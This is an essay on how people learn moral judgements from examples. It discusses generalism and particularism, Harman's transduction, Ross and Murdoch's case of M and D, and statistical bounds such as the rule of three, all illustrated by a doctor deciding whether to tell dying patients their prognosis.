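Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem supports O'Neill's point about resemblance. Suppose the doctor records only two things about each patient: whether he is over seventy, and whether his family has asked for silence. This gives four types of patient, which can form sixteen groups, counting the empty group and the group of all four. Any two different types appear together in exactly four of these groups, whether they differ in one feature or both. If every group counts equally, no two types are more alike than any other two. Watanabe proved this for any finite number of features. The doctor can therefore learn from resemblances only if she gives some groups more importance than others.

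So something has to pick out the relevant resemblances, but it may not be a principle. The doctor might be struck by the fact that her patient has two children at school, and pay no attention to his bed number. O'Neill's account of principles makes this easier to believe. She holds, with Kant, that principles are always too general to determine exactly what to do. Applying them takes judgement, and no rule can replace judgement, because applying that rule would take judgement too. On her view, neither principles nor examples can guide action alone. But if the doctor needs untaught judgement to see which principle fits her case, Winch could ask why the same judgement can't show her which example fits it.

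O'Neill also discusses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre that seems to count against principles. A young man in occupied France could not decide whether to stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French, and Sartre wanted to show that no moral code could choose for him. O'Neill argues that the story moves only readers who see the point of both personal devotion and public duty, so the example depends on the principles whose limits it exposes. This may slightly overstate the case. Readers have to see that the mother's need and the occupation both matter, but they can do so without having in mind any general statement about mothers or countries.

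### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

Generalists hold that moral judgement depends on moral principles, and particularists deny this. After meeting a limited number of right and wrong acts, a learner can apply the words "right" and "wrong" to new ones. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defended generalism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) by arguing that finite training could not equip her to do this unless there was a pattern for her to learn.

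The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their reasoning in steps. Two worlds that are alike in every natural respect, roughly every respect that people can describe without moral terms, must also be alike in every moral respect. So there must be a true statement, perhaps an endlessly long one, of this form:

for every act *x*, if *x* is N₁ or N₂ or N₃ and so on, then *x* is right

Each N is a full natural description of one way for an act to be right, including the world in which the act takes place. Particularists can accept this much. A full description of a right act includes many details irrelevant to its rightness. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example of an act having taken place east of Hollywood. A list of such descriptions explains nothing, and neither side counts it as a principle.

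Jackson, Pettit and Smith then argue that the descriptions on the list must have something in common. Suppose someone had tossed a coin for every possible kind of act to decide whether to call it "right". A student who had memorised a thousand results would still have to guess the next one, and would guess correctly about half the time. People do far better with new acts, so they must have picked up a shared feature from the acts they have met. For Jackson, Pettit and Smith, a true statement connecting that feature with rightness is a moral principle.

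The particularist Jonathan Dancy replied that people can learn a word without learning anything that all its instances share. He appealed to Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory of concepts. A child who learns that birds typically fly, have feathers and have wings can recognise a penguin as a bird because it has enough of these features, although it can't fly. Similarly, someone might learn what right acts are typically like, and recognise an unusual one because it is similar enough to the typical ones.

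This is a good reply to the claim that all right acts must share a feature, but a weaker reply to the claim that there must be a pattern. Suppose a child gives an animal one point each for wings, feathers, a beak, flight and laying eggs, and calls it a bird if it scores at least four. No single feature is necessary, but a simple machine could apply the test. If "right" works like this, there is the regularity Jackson, Pettit and Smith wanted, although it may be nothing like the principles that Kant or the utilitarians defended. The learner might be unable to state it, and the list of typical features might not explain why an act is right, just as having a beak doesn't explain why a penguin is a bird.

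The argument has two further limits. First, the pattern has to extend only as far as people's competence does, and most people are much surer about murder than about a prognosis. Second, a learner may pick up only the pattern in her teachers' judgements, which could be mistaken. Particularists can't make much use of this second point, because they usually agree with generalists that people have some moral knowledge. The point matters more to an empiricist who wants to know what the examples justify.

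Other generalists start from the knowledge of a morally wise person, who judges reliably in many new kinds of situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that she could do this only if only a finite number of considerations could count as reasons, and only a finite number of circumstances could alter those reasons, in regular ways. Otherwise, they say, she could never check that nothing had undermined her judgement. Critics reply that knowledge does not usually require ruling out everything that could go wrong, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in completely new situations. It is also unclear why the limits of human minds should determine how complicated morality is.

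### Sensitivity without a code

John McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what a good person has learned. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what kindness requires. However carefully she tried to turn this sensitivity into a code, a case would eventually arise in which following the code mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind, because the code had failed to capture what she thought. He says that she knows what to do, occasion by occasion, "by being a certain kind of person" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

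McDowell can agree that kind acts have something in common, but he thinks perhaps only someone who shares the concerns of kind people can see it. An observer might know the tone of voice, the dose of morphine and the length of every visit, and still be unable to predict which acts kind people would call kind. This gives a particularist another answer to the pattern argument, which is that there is a pattern, but nobody can state it without moral words. The encyclopedia points out a gap in this answer. Even if people could not learn the word "kind" from a description in neutral terms, someone who already knew which acts were kind might discover such a description.

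Generalists add that perception and principles are compatible. English grammar has rules, but an English speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without thinking of one. The doctor's sense that a brisk reassurance would be unkind might likewise depend on a principle she has never formulated.

One difficulty with the comparison to perception is that the doctor needs to know whether telling the man would be right before she tells him, and she can't perceive an act that hasn't happened. Smith, in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, argues that particularists who rely on this metaphor also risk adopting an atomistic kind of empiricism, which roughly means treating each situation as if its moral character could be seen in isolation from other situations. If it could, the doctor would not need her twenty cases. But McDowell's kind person developed her sensitivity through upbringing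 and experience, so her earlier cases must affect how she sees the next one.

### Reasons that change direction

Dancy's main argument for particularism is that a reason can change with its context. A fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against a similar act in another, or may not count either way. Philosophers call this holism about reasons. Atomism is the opposing view that if a fact is a reason in one case, it is the same kind of reason in every case.

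The encyclopedia's example is a funny remark, such as one a doctor might make about the hospital soup. If her patient has been joking with her all morning, the fact that the remark is funny is a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the room has become too gloomy. If the patient has just learned that his cancer has spread, the remark is still funny, but that is now a reason against making it, because a joke would treat his news lightly. If the patient is under anaesthetic, perhaps the fact that the remark is funny gives her no reason either way.

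In such cases, Dancy distinguishes a reason from the circumstances that affect it. The first patient's good mood enables the fact that the joke is funny to be a reason for making it, but the mood is not a further reason. The gloom in the room intensifies the reason, and other circumstances can weaken or disable it. A disabled reason differs from an outweighed one. If the doctor breaks a promise to meet a friend because a patient is bleeding, the promise still counted, and she may owe the friend an apology. But a promise that the friend extracted by threats may never have counted at all.

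One of the two main generalist replies is that Dancy has described the reason incompletely. On this view, the doctor's full reason for making the joke is that it would amuse a receptive patient without hurting anyone, and that counts in favour of a remark wherever it is true. But full reasons could become so long and detailed that the same one would seldom occur twice. It would also be odd to say that the doctor acted for a reason when most of it never crossed her mind.

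The other reply is that a principle can include the circumstances on which a reason depends. For example, the principle might be that a promise gives a person a reason to keep it if the promise was informed and voluntary, it doesn't require anything wrong, and the other person hasn't cancelled it. Nobody has shown that this list of conditions is complete. Some generalists leave the list open and say that breaking a promise is wrong in suitable conditions, but unless they explain what makes conditions suitable, the principle doesn't specify when breaking a promise is wrong.

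The joke suggests how such an explanation might go. Humour counts in favour of a remark when the remark would give someone innocent pleasure, and the second and third patients would not enjoy the joke. The exceptions then follow from what makes humour valuable. Dancy thinks it would be a "cosmic accident" if reasons fitted a set of principles. But if he is wrong about why humour matters, the fit might not be an accident. Holism is compatible with principles that allow for context, so it does not by itself settle which view is right.

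Holism makes learning from examples harder. If being funny counted in favour of telling a joke this morning, an atomist can at least infer that it will count in favour of telling the next one. On Dancy's view, being funny might count against telling the next one. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* raises this as a problem for particularists, who must explain how anyone can gain moral knowledge from experience without grasping something that applies generally.

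Dancy answers that people learn from experience what sorts of features can matter and what difference they can make. The doctor learns to consider whether a patient will enjoy a joke, though she doesn't learn that humour always helps. This may not be enough to guide her, because if any feature might count in any direction, she can't work out what to do now from a list of features that have mattered before. Some particularists therefore add that certain features have a default status. Pain, for example, is bad by default, so only a case in which it isn't bad needs further explanation. The colour of shoelaces has no such status, even if red laces are on one occasion a signal to an accomplice in a crime. Defaults would give a learner something useful to carry from case to case, but philosophers disagree about what defaults are, and one that people can learn and state looks much like a modest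 principle.

### From old cases straight to a new one

Gilbert Harman defends examples in another way. He thinks someone can be justified in accepting a judgement about a particular case without first accepting, even tacitly, an exceptionless general principle, because people can sometimes use transduction, which means inferring a conclusion about a new case directly from old ones.

The basic idea is older than the name. Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, finds it in Mill and in Bertrand Russell. Russell considered the familiar argument that all men are mortal, that Socrates is a man, and that Socrates is therefore mortal. What people really know is that certain men, A, B and C, have died. Russell thought they would do better to argue straight from A, B and C to Socrates. If all men are mortal then Socrates is, but Socrates could be mortal even if some other man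 were not. On the same evidence, then:

probability that Socrates is mortal ≥ probability that all men are mortal

Someone who reasons from a general statement about men has to defend a claim about every man who will ever live, even though she only wants to know about one.

Harman takes transduction from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well methods of learning from data perform. Unlike in Russell's argument, the learner in Vladimir Vapnik's version uses information about which new cases have come up, even though nobody has yet told her the right answers for them.

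Suppose the doctor is confident about two past patients. One asked two questions about his illness, and it was right not to volunteer the prognosis. The other asked ten, and it was right to tell her. A new patient has asked five. Five is closer to two than to ten, so if the doctor goes by the nearest past case, she will not volunteer the prognosis. But suppose she has four more new patients, who have asked six, seven, eight and nine questions. The patients who asked five to ten questions now form a cluster, separate from the one who asked two. If patients in the same cluster usually want the same thing, the man who asked five belongs with the woman who asked ten, and the doctor should tell him.

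| Patient | Questions asked | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Past patient | 2 | Do not volunteer the prognosis |
| New patient | 5 | Tell, because of the cluster |
| Other new patients | 6, 7, 8, 9 | Tell |
| Past patient | 10 | Tell |

The other new patients changed her conclusion, although she didn't know what was right for any of them. She also reached her new conclusion without adopting a rule about how many questions are enough. She has no view about a patient who asks three or four questions, and she doesn't need one, because no such patient is on the ward.

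According to Harman, results in learning theory show that direct inference of this kind can be more effective than inferring a general rule and then applying it. He concludes that it can be reasonable, in morality as elsewhere. He considers it a difficult question for psychology whether people actually reason this way, about morals or anything else.

Thagard thinks psychologists had already answered part of this question. They have long studied reasoning by analogy, which goes from case to case, and on one theory of concepts, people store particular instances and compare new ones with them without forming a general description. So there was decent evidence that people reason directly from old cases to new ones. But the mathematics favours Vapnik's method, which also uses information about the new cases, and Thagard knew of no theory of concept learning, and no experiment, in which people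 used such information in that way.

Whatever psychologists find, transduction is a counterexample to the claim that a person can reason from one case to another only by using a stated general principle. But the person must still decide which resemblances matter, so O'Neill's question applies here too. The doctor compared her patients by the number of questions they had asked. If she had compared them by age, she would have found different clusters and perhaps reached a different conclusion. She also relied on the general assumption that patients in the same cluster want the same thing, though this is hardly a moral principle.

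General rules also have uses that a purely transductive learner would miss. Thagard argues that people want to understand things as well as be right about them. Someone who has seen many drunk people may correctly classify a staggering stranger as drunk by comparing him with them, but to explain why he is staggering, she needs the generalisation that heavy drinking impairs motor control. If the doctor's patient asks why she told him when her colleagues tell nobody, "you resembled an earlier patient" is a poor answer, because he will want to know in what respect he resembled that patient and why it mattered.

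### Ross on how people come to know general duties

W. D. Ross gave both examples and principles an essential role. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several prima facie duties, including to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude and avoid harming others. A prima facie duty is a consideration that always counts morally but can be outweighed by another. Ross thought the general principles stating these duties were self-evident, which suggests that people could know them without examples.

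But Ross thought a person must reach a certain maturity and give these principles enough attention before she can see that they need no proof. He compared this with learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, and that the same is true of balls on a wire. By reflecting on such cases, she comes to see that two and two must make four. In the same way, a person first sees that keeping one particular promise counts in favour of an act, then sees the same about another promise, and eventually understands that it is in the nature of promises that keeping them counts in an act's favour.

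In this process, examples come first and let us see a general truth, but they aren't a sample from which we infer it. A child who sees that two and two make four doesn't become a little surer with every extra pair of matches, or wonder whether it fails for other objects. Likewise, once someone has seen a general moral truth through particular acts, its support no longer depends on how many acts they have seen. If Ross is right, a few examples could be enough for a general moral principle, and the doctor need not worry that she has seen only twenty.

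Ross did not extend this confidence to decisions. His principles are contributory, and he thought no general rule could specify what a person ought to do when these principles conflict. The doctor has to consider the details of her case, and can reach only a more or less probable opinion about what to do. So for Ross, people come to know principles through examples, but they still need judgement to decide particular cases.

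Both sides have attacked Ross's position. Dancy would say that even a promise does not always count, and uses promises made under duress to show it. Ross could restrict the duty to promises made freely, but needing to do so casts some doubt on how self-evident the original duty was. An empiricist might object that what seems self-evident to a mature person may depend on which cases she grew up with. Many of the doctor's older colleagues probably thought it self-evident that a doctor should protect dying patients from bad news. The comparison with arithmetic is weakest here, because children who learn from different matches end up agreeing about arithmetic.

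### Needing a sense of relevance

People can learn from an example without first being able to state a principle. Those who rejected the definition of justice in the *Republic* knew that it would be wrong to return the weapon, though they had no definition of their own. Transduction shows that a general rule is not even needed as an intermediate step. If Ross is right, people come to know principles through particular acts, so they could hardly have needed the principles first.

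It is harder to assess the claim that people must rely on a principle even if they cannot state it. The pattern argument gives good reason to think that moral learners pick up some regularity. Whether that regularity counts as a principle depends on what a principle must be. If any pattern that guides a person's judgements counts, almost everyone relies on principles, including McDowell's kind person. If a principle must also be brief, hold without exception and explain why acts are right, neither O'Neill nor Jackson, Pettit and Smith have shown that learners rely on one.

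O'Neill's argument does establish the weaker claim that nobody can learn what to do from an example without some sense of which features matter, because otherwise every case would resemble every other equally. The doctor had this sense when she noticed her patient's children and ignored his bed number. This sense need not be a statement she accepts, and she can have it about one kind of case but not another. It may also change as she learns. A complaint from a bereaved family might teach her that it matters whether a patient has affairs to settle, which she had never thought to ask.

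An empiricist can accept this without giving up much. A sense of relevance can come partly from earlier examples, as the overhypotheses in Ayars and Nichols's experiments came from earlier rules, and partly from whatever people are born with. But she can no longer hold that examples alone justify a judgement. Two doctors could watch the same twenty conversations and reasonably draw different lessons, because one had learned to notice the families' wishes and the other what the patients asked. When they disagree, they will need to say which features they think matter and why, and a stated principle then becomes useful even to people who learned without one.

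## Why moral learning may have no end

A doctor who has learned to notice new features may go back over a case she has known for years and learn more from it, so her moral learning could continue even if she never met another patient. Iris Murdoch thought moral learning often works this way. In her best-known example, a woman learns about someone she may never see again.

### The mother-in-law and the daughter-in-law

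The example comes from *The Idea of Perfection*, Murdoch's essay in The Yale Review. A mother, M, feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. She grants that D is good-hearted but finds her unpolished, pert, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile. She dislikes D's accent and clothes, and thinks her son has married beneath him. But M, a very "correct" person, behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show.

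Murdoch wants whatever happens next to happen only in M's mind, so she supposes that the young couple have emigrated or that D has died. M could go on thinking that her poor son married a silly, vulgar girl. But she is intelligent and capable of self-criticism. She admits that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually, with no change in her outward behaviour, she comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, gay rather than noisy, and delightfully youthful rather than childish.

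Murdoch used this story to argue against a view she found in Stuart Hampshire and other philosophers of her time. On that view, people learn what a decision is by watching someone say "I have decided" and then act, and the concept consists only of this outward pattern. Since M's conduct doesn't change, a defender of the view can say only that M would now describe D differently if she spoke her mind. Murdoch objects that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in the meantime, whereas M has been active and has done something worth doing.

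The story also matters to a moral empiricist. The girl who worked out her parents' rules needed examples to choose between candidate rules, but M's trouble lay in the words she used to describe her examples. She had counted every loud laugh as vulgar, so a hundred more would only have made her surer, and she had to reconsider the word "vulgar" instead. Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, concludes that someone's interpretation of a person can improve without any new fact about that person. An empiricist can accept this if experience includes rethinking what one has already seen, but then the number of cases a person has seen doesn't measure how much they have learned.

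### Two reasons why the task is endless

Murdoch writes that M, confronted with D, has "an endless task". One reason is that M's efforts fall short of the concepts she already has. She wants to be just to D and knows roughly what that involves, but she is still a little jealous and remembers slights more easily than kindnesses.

Moral learning may also have no end because M's concepts change as she looks. At first, she may think that being just to D means not blaming her unfairly. Later she may think it also means asking what those family dinners were like for D. Murdoch says that people have a different image of courage at forty from the one they had at twenty. A child might first learn the word "love" from the lamb that followed Mary to school. Jamieson imagines an ex-lover who follows Mary in the same way when she doesn't want him to, and an adult has learned not to call that love.

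M falls short of her concepts, and the concepts themselves change, so she can't measure her progress against a fixed standard. She may also come to judge past acts differently. Mac Cumhaill, in *Getting the measure of Murdoch's Good*, points out that an act that looked courageous to someone at twenty may look foolhardy to her at forty. Some of this change starts outside the individual. Hämäläinen, in *Murdoch on ethical formation in a changing world*, argues that the shared standards by which people recognise goodness also alter within a lifetime, and mentions gender roles and responsibility for the environment. As these standards change, someone may come to describe her own marriage in words that nobody had taught her when she married.

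Neither reason proves that moral learning must go on forever, since a concept could change for thirty years and then settle. Murdoch presents the endlessness as an empirical fact about how human beings deal with each other or, for those who like the term, as a synthetic a priori truth, a truth about the world that people can know without observing it. Clarke's *Iris Murdoch* (2025) sets out the grounds for it: each person is unique and has a history, nobody can take in the whole of the world in which people meet, and the ego of the person looking distorts what she sees. These are good reasons to doubt that M will ever fully understand D, but weaker reasons to doubt that she could settle a narrower question, such as whether D meant a particular remark as an insult.

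### An ideal limit

For Murdoch, a perfect understanding of D is an ideal limit. M can never reach it, but it gives her efforts a direction. The word "limit" may suggest mathematics, where the numbers

1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, …

never reach 1 although the gap halves at every step. Anyone who wants to be within a thousandth of 1 needs only ten steps. If moral understanding were like this, M could get as close to the truth about D as she liked in a finite time, and it would hardly matter that she never arrived.

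But Murdoch says her limit always recedes. M is more like a walker who reaches what looked like the summit and sees a higher ridge behind it. M may be able to tell that she has improved without knowing how far she is from perfection. Mac Cumhaill quotes a later essay in which Murdoch says that people can see that A is better than B without having the ideal "taped". A doctor can recognise that her second talk with a dying man went better than her first, though she has no idea what a perfect one would be like.

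Murdoch thought that Reason was an ideal limit for Kant too, because she took his term "Idea of Reason" to express an endless aspiration to perfection. If she is right, replacing examples with Kant's principles would not end moral learning. However, only one of her two reasons fits Kant well. He thought that people fall short of the moral law, but not that the law changes as they study it. He wrote in the *Groundwork* that people need no philosophy to know what they must do to be good.

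### Four meanings of "endless"

People who call moral learning endless may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it means for M | Whether Murdoch asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| No judgement is ever certain | However long she looks, she could be wrong about D | Only in part: she says that M's attempt to see D justly is always fallible, but not that every moral judgement is doubtful |
| Knowledge is never complete | There is always more to understand about D | Yes |
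| Concepts stay open to revision | What she means by "dignified" or "just" may change again | Yes |
| Attention to a person may never cease | She can never properly say that she has finished with D | Yes, but not that she must finish before she acts |

These claims are distinct but easy to confuse. Even if M will never know everything about D, she can be certain that D nursed her son through an illness. Similarly, a concept can change without overturning earlier judgements. Someone whose image of courage has changed since she was twenty may still think that the firefighter she admired then was brave.

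Murdoch thought people could act even though moral learning is an endless task. In The Yale Review she describes simple choices that people make for ordinary public reasons, such as paying a bill or going somewhere because they promised to. Harder choices depend on attention built up over a long time, so most of the choosing is done before the moment of decision. She even thought that someone who attended properly would have no choices left. When a patient asks what his scan showed, for example, a doctor who has come to know him well may find that she can't bring herself to lie to him. Her attention to him is unfinished, but it has made the decision easier.

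### A sceptical argument from endlessness

Someone could still use the endlessness of moral learning to argue that nobody should be confident about morality:

1. A person is justified in being confident of a moral judgement only if no further learning could overturn it.
2. Further learning could always overturn it.
3. So nobody is ever justified in being confident of a moral judgement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

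The first premise is too demanding, because the same standard would rule out ordinary empirical knowledge. The young doctor is confident that her patient has cancer because a biopsy confirmed it, though she might learn tomorrow that the laboratory mixed up two samples. If confidence required that no further learning could overturn her judgement, she could not justifiably be confident of the diagnosis, or of what she ate this morning. Murdoch's essay opens with the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart saying that time is unreal and G. E. Moore replying that he has just had his breakfast. A similar reply works here, because it is much clearer that the doctor may rely on the biopsy than that confidence must be immune to everything she could learn.

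A determined sceptic could also give up ordinary knowledge, but then his objection would not be specific to morality. He might instead say that biopsies have a record of success that moral judgements lack. This objection is more serious, but it is about how reliable moral learning is, and it would apply even if moral learning came to an end.

The premise wrongly assumes that the mere possibility of learning more is a reason for doubt. Realising that she was jealous gave M a reason to distrust her opinion of D, but the thought that she might one day realise something or other would not have. In formal accounts of learning, some learners reach the right answer and keep it but can never tell that they have finished.

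The second premise is plausible for M's opinion of D, but it is doubtful that it holds for every moral judgement. One possible exception is the judgement that it is wrong to burn an animal alive to enjoy its screams, which avoids the word "cruelty" because that word already suggests wrongdoing. Someone who thought she had seen such an act could learn that the fire was an accident, or learn more about why such an act is wrong. But it is hard to describe anything she could learn that would show the act was all right, and some philosophers think that convictions like this one need no evidence.

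The sceptic can reply that people once felt just as sure that some human beings were slaves by nature. This shows that feeling sure is not enough, and that failing to imagine a correction is weak evidence that none is possible. But the belief in natural slavery depended on claims about what enslaved people were like, which others could have tested by listening to them. The judgement about the animal depends on little more than its pain and the reason someone inflicted it. The sceptic therefore needs to explain what further learning could change about this judgement, rather than only list other people's mistakes.

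M's judgement that she should not be rude to D also stayed stable, even though her opinion of D's character changed almost completely.

### When new concepts corrupt

Someone who spent years among people who burned animals for sport might stop seeing anything wrong with it, and the change might feel to her just like learning. Murdoch recognised this danger, writing that change for the worse is more common than change for the better, and that "a smart set of concepts may be a most efficient instrument of corruption".

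Suppose the young doctor moves to a ward where the staff call patients who ask a lot of questions "difficult". After a few months she takes a question about prognosis as a sign of a difficult patient, and each further question as confirmation. This is a harder problem than the sceptic's point that she might be mistaken, because the learning that should correct her mistakes has given her a new one.

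M might find it hard to tell whether her change of view was an improvement. Murdoch allows that M might have looked again out of justice or love, or simply because she did not like to think that her son had made a mistake. Murdoch stipulates that M was not deluding herself in the case she has in mind, but admits that in real life it might be very hard to decide whether someone was. There is some reason for suspicion, because the new words Murdoch lists turn D's faults into charms, and none of them accounts for the times when D was positively rude.

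Clarke's reading suggests a way for M to check herself. Murdoch thought that the ego invents fantasies to protect people from painful facts, so M can ask what her view of D spares her. Clarke also stresses that compassion, for Murdoch, is realistic and has nothing to do with seeing only the good in people, so a just view of D might include that she was sometimes rude. This check can expose flattery, but it can't settle which view is accurate, because both of M's views benefit her. The earlier one let her feel superior, and the later one lets her think that her son married well. A painful view isn't automatically more accurate either, since, as Clarke notes, an inferiority complex can also put the self at the centre of everything.

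M might instead compare the two views directly, since she doesn't need a perfect understanding of D to see that one is better. But she has to compare them using the concepts she has now, and the doctor on the new ward would prefer her later view too. Murdoch applied a stricter test to philosophical theories. She hoped that her theory could explain why people were attracted to its rivals, and that the rivals could not explain why people were attracted to hers. M's later view explains her earlier one as a product of snobbery and jealousy, but the earlier view can also explain the later one as a mother's wishful thinking about her son's marriage.

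In *Thin as a Needle, Quick as a Flash*, Samuel attributes M's original fault to class more than to natural selfishness. M objected to D's accent, dress and manners, although D was no threat to her material interests. If this is right, it may help M to ask who taught her to think of dignity as she does and whom that idea excludes. The evidence for this lies partly outside her own mind. A warmer view is also not always a more just one. Samuel warns that sympathy can go to the wrong person, and cites Kate Manne's term "himpathy" for excessive sympathy with a man over the woman he has wronged.

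Jamieson emphasises humility and the struggle to find better words. The philosopher Stanley Cavell thought that M merely overcame her snobbery in one case. Jamieson replies that M recognised that her ready-made concepts did not do justice to D, and that this kind of learning can transform how a person sees the world. This describes real learning well, but M would find it difficult to use the description to test whether she had really learned, because "refreshingly simple" is almost as much of a stock phrase as "silly vulgar girl". Humility makes a person willing to accept correction, but the correction can be wrong, and a humble doctor might pick up the ward's vocabulary faster than an arrogant one.

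Recent work has not produced a decisive test either. In *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, Liberti (2025) reads Murdoch as holding that moral progress is the same thing as progress in knowledge. Liberti thinks this view allows for people's natural lack of control over their own thinking without ruling out moral progress. But if becoming more just to D, the daughter-in-law in Murdoch's example, is the same thing as seeing her more accurately, then M, her mother-in-law, can't use one to check the other.

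Refusing all new concepts to avoid corruption would also mean refusing those that could improve moral thought. Tyagi (2026), in *Living ethically through our concepts*, argues that moral concepts need improving because they guide and constrain what people do, and mentions "sexism" and "racism" as concepts that have become central to moral thought. Someone who has the concept of sexism can see a pattern in slights that once seemed unconnected. But knowing that people need better concepts is not enough to tell which new ones are better.

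The answer also depends on whether moral concepts only track moral reality or also help create it. According to a symposium in Syndicate, Matthew Congdon holds that they do both. If he is right, a bad vocabulary might partly create what it describes, as when patients become difficult because the staff treat them as difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes Murdoch as a Platonic moral realist. For a realist, there is a truth about D that M can get right or wrong, whatever words she uses. That truth makes improvement different from self-deception, but it doesn't give M a way to tell them apart.

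Murdoch's most practical suggestion is that M could get help from someone who knew D and whose way of describing people M could understand. D's sister, for example, would have no particular wish to think well of M's son. Her disagreement would be worth hearing, though her agreement would not prove M right, since she might share other prejudices with M. M could also check what her new descriptions of D imply. If D was spontaneous and meant no harm, she would probably be sorry to learn that her remark had hurt someone.

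M can't make that last check, because Murdoch supposes that D is dead or abroad. Murdoch does this to show that M's learning could be wholly inward, but it also makes it unusually hard for M to find out whether she has learned anything. The doctor, by contrast, can ask people. If she begins to wonder whether "difficult" is the right word for a patient, she can ask him why he has so many questions, and ask his wife whether he was always like that.

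## How many examples justify a judgement, and when to stop looking

Asking the patient may be the best thing the doctor can do this afternoon, but she would still like to know how far to trust the twenty cases she has already seen. Statisticians and learning theorists have worked out how much a given number of examples can support under stated assumptions, and decision theorists have a rule for when learning more is no longer worthwhile. Most of this work was not about ethics, so she can use the results only to the extent that their assumptions hold for moral judgements.

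### A record with no exceptions

Suppose silence went well in all twenty cases. How often might it still go wrong? If it goes wrong at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it goes well *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give such a record a 5 per cent chance is the solution of:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without an exception, she can be 95 per cent confident that the exception rate is below about 1 per cent. After 20 such cases, the formula gives an upper limit of 15 per cent, and the exact limit is about 14 per cent.

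Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their operations. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest.

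The 95 per cent describes how often this method succeeds, not the probability that silence is safe, which also depends on what the doctor thought beforehand. If she began by treating every exception rate as equally likely, her estimate after twenty good outcomes should be 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. Another common way of starting without an opinion gives 2.4 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) cites conflicts of this kind as a reason to use whatever one already knows, and adds that relying on the upper limit out of caution can backfire in making a decision. Suppose the doctor knows from long records that telling such patients goes badly one time in ten. She will tell if she takes the risk of silence to be the upper limit of 14 per cent, but keep quiet if she takes it to be 4.5 per cent. Using the worst plausible figure for only one option biases her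 against the option with the shorter record.

The formula also holds only if the cases are independent and she would have noticed any exception. If three consultants made all twenty decisions out of habit, and each habit is either sound or unsound as a whole, she has only three independent cases and the upper limit is 63 per cent. If she would have noticed only half the bad outcomes, because patients went home before they guessed the truth, the limit for twenty independent cases rises from 14 to 28 per cent.

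Lowering the limit takes a long time. At one dying patient a week, she would need almost six years to see 300 cases. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases, or about fifty-eight years.

### Choosing a rule after seeing the cases

The rule of three applies to a rule that the doctor had in mind before she saw the cases. Most moral learners see some cases first and then adopt a rule that fits them. With enough candidate rules, a bad one will probably fit twenty cases by luck, so a guarantee has to account for the number of candidates.

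Say there are *H* rules on the list, one of them correct, and call a rule bad if it gives the wrong verdict in more than a proportion *e* of cases. The chance that a particular bad rule fits *n* independent examples is at most (1 − *e*)ⁿ. There are fewer than *H* bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits is at most *H* times that. To keep this chance below a tolerated level *d*, it is enough to have:

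*n* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

With 1,000 rules, and with *e* and *d* both at 0.05, the right-hand side is a little over 198, so 199 examples suffice. Before the doctor sees the examples, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that any listed rule that fits them all will be wrong in no more than 5 per cent of new cases.

If there is only one rule on the list, ln *H* is zero and the formula reduces to the rule of three, which requires 60 examples. The other 139 are needed because the rule was chosen after seeing the evidence. If someone chooses from 1,000 rules after twenty cases, the same formula guarantees only an error rate below about 50 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin.

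The length of the list usually matters less than one might expect. Suppose the doctor records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether he has asked about his illness and whether he has children at school. She might consider only rules that, for each fact, require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. Or she might allow any rule, however arbitrarily it divides the 1,024 possible types of patient.

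| Rules on the list | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, chosen in advance | 1 | 60 |
| A list of a thousand | 1,000 | 199 |
| Each of ten facts required, excluded or ignored | 59,049 | 280 |
| Any division of the 1,024 types | 2 to the power 1,024 | 14,256 |

The last list is useless for learning. There are about fourteen examples for each type of patient, but if someone had seen every type except one, half the rules that fit her examples would favour telling the remaining type and half would oppose it. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, conclude that choosing the rule that best fits the data makes sense only if the rules one considers are significantly limited. The learner has to start with those limits, just as the girl who learned her parents' rules needed prior probabilities.

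Harman and Kulkarni would rather judge a method of learning by how likely it is to reach correct conclusions than by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting methods and beliefs to each other until they fit. Many philosophers hold that people can justify their methods only by reflective equilibrium, but Harman and Kulkarni think there is considerable evidence that its results are fragile and unreliable. Their approach suits a moral empiricist, who would like a better reason for trusting a rule than that it fits her other opinions. But to measure how often a method is correct, someone has to know the correct answers.

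### Infinite lists of rules

Many lists of rules are infinite. "Tell every patient younger than *a*" is a different rule for each value of *a*, and *a* could be 60, 60.5 or any number in between. The formula doesn't work when *H* is infinite, but these rules are not very flexible. If the doctor has two patients, aged 45 and 70, no rule of this form could require her to tell the older one and not the younger.

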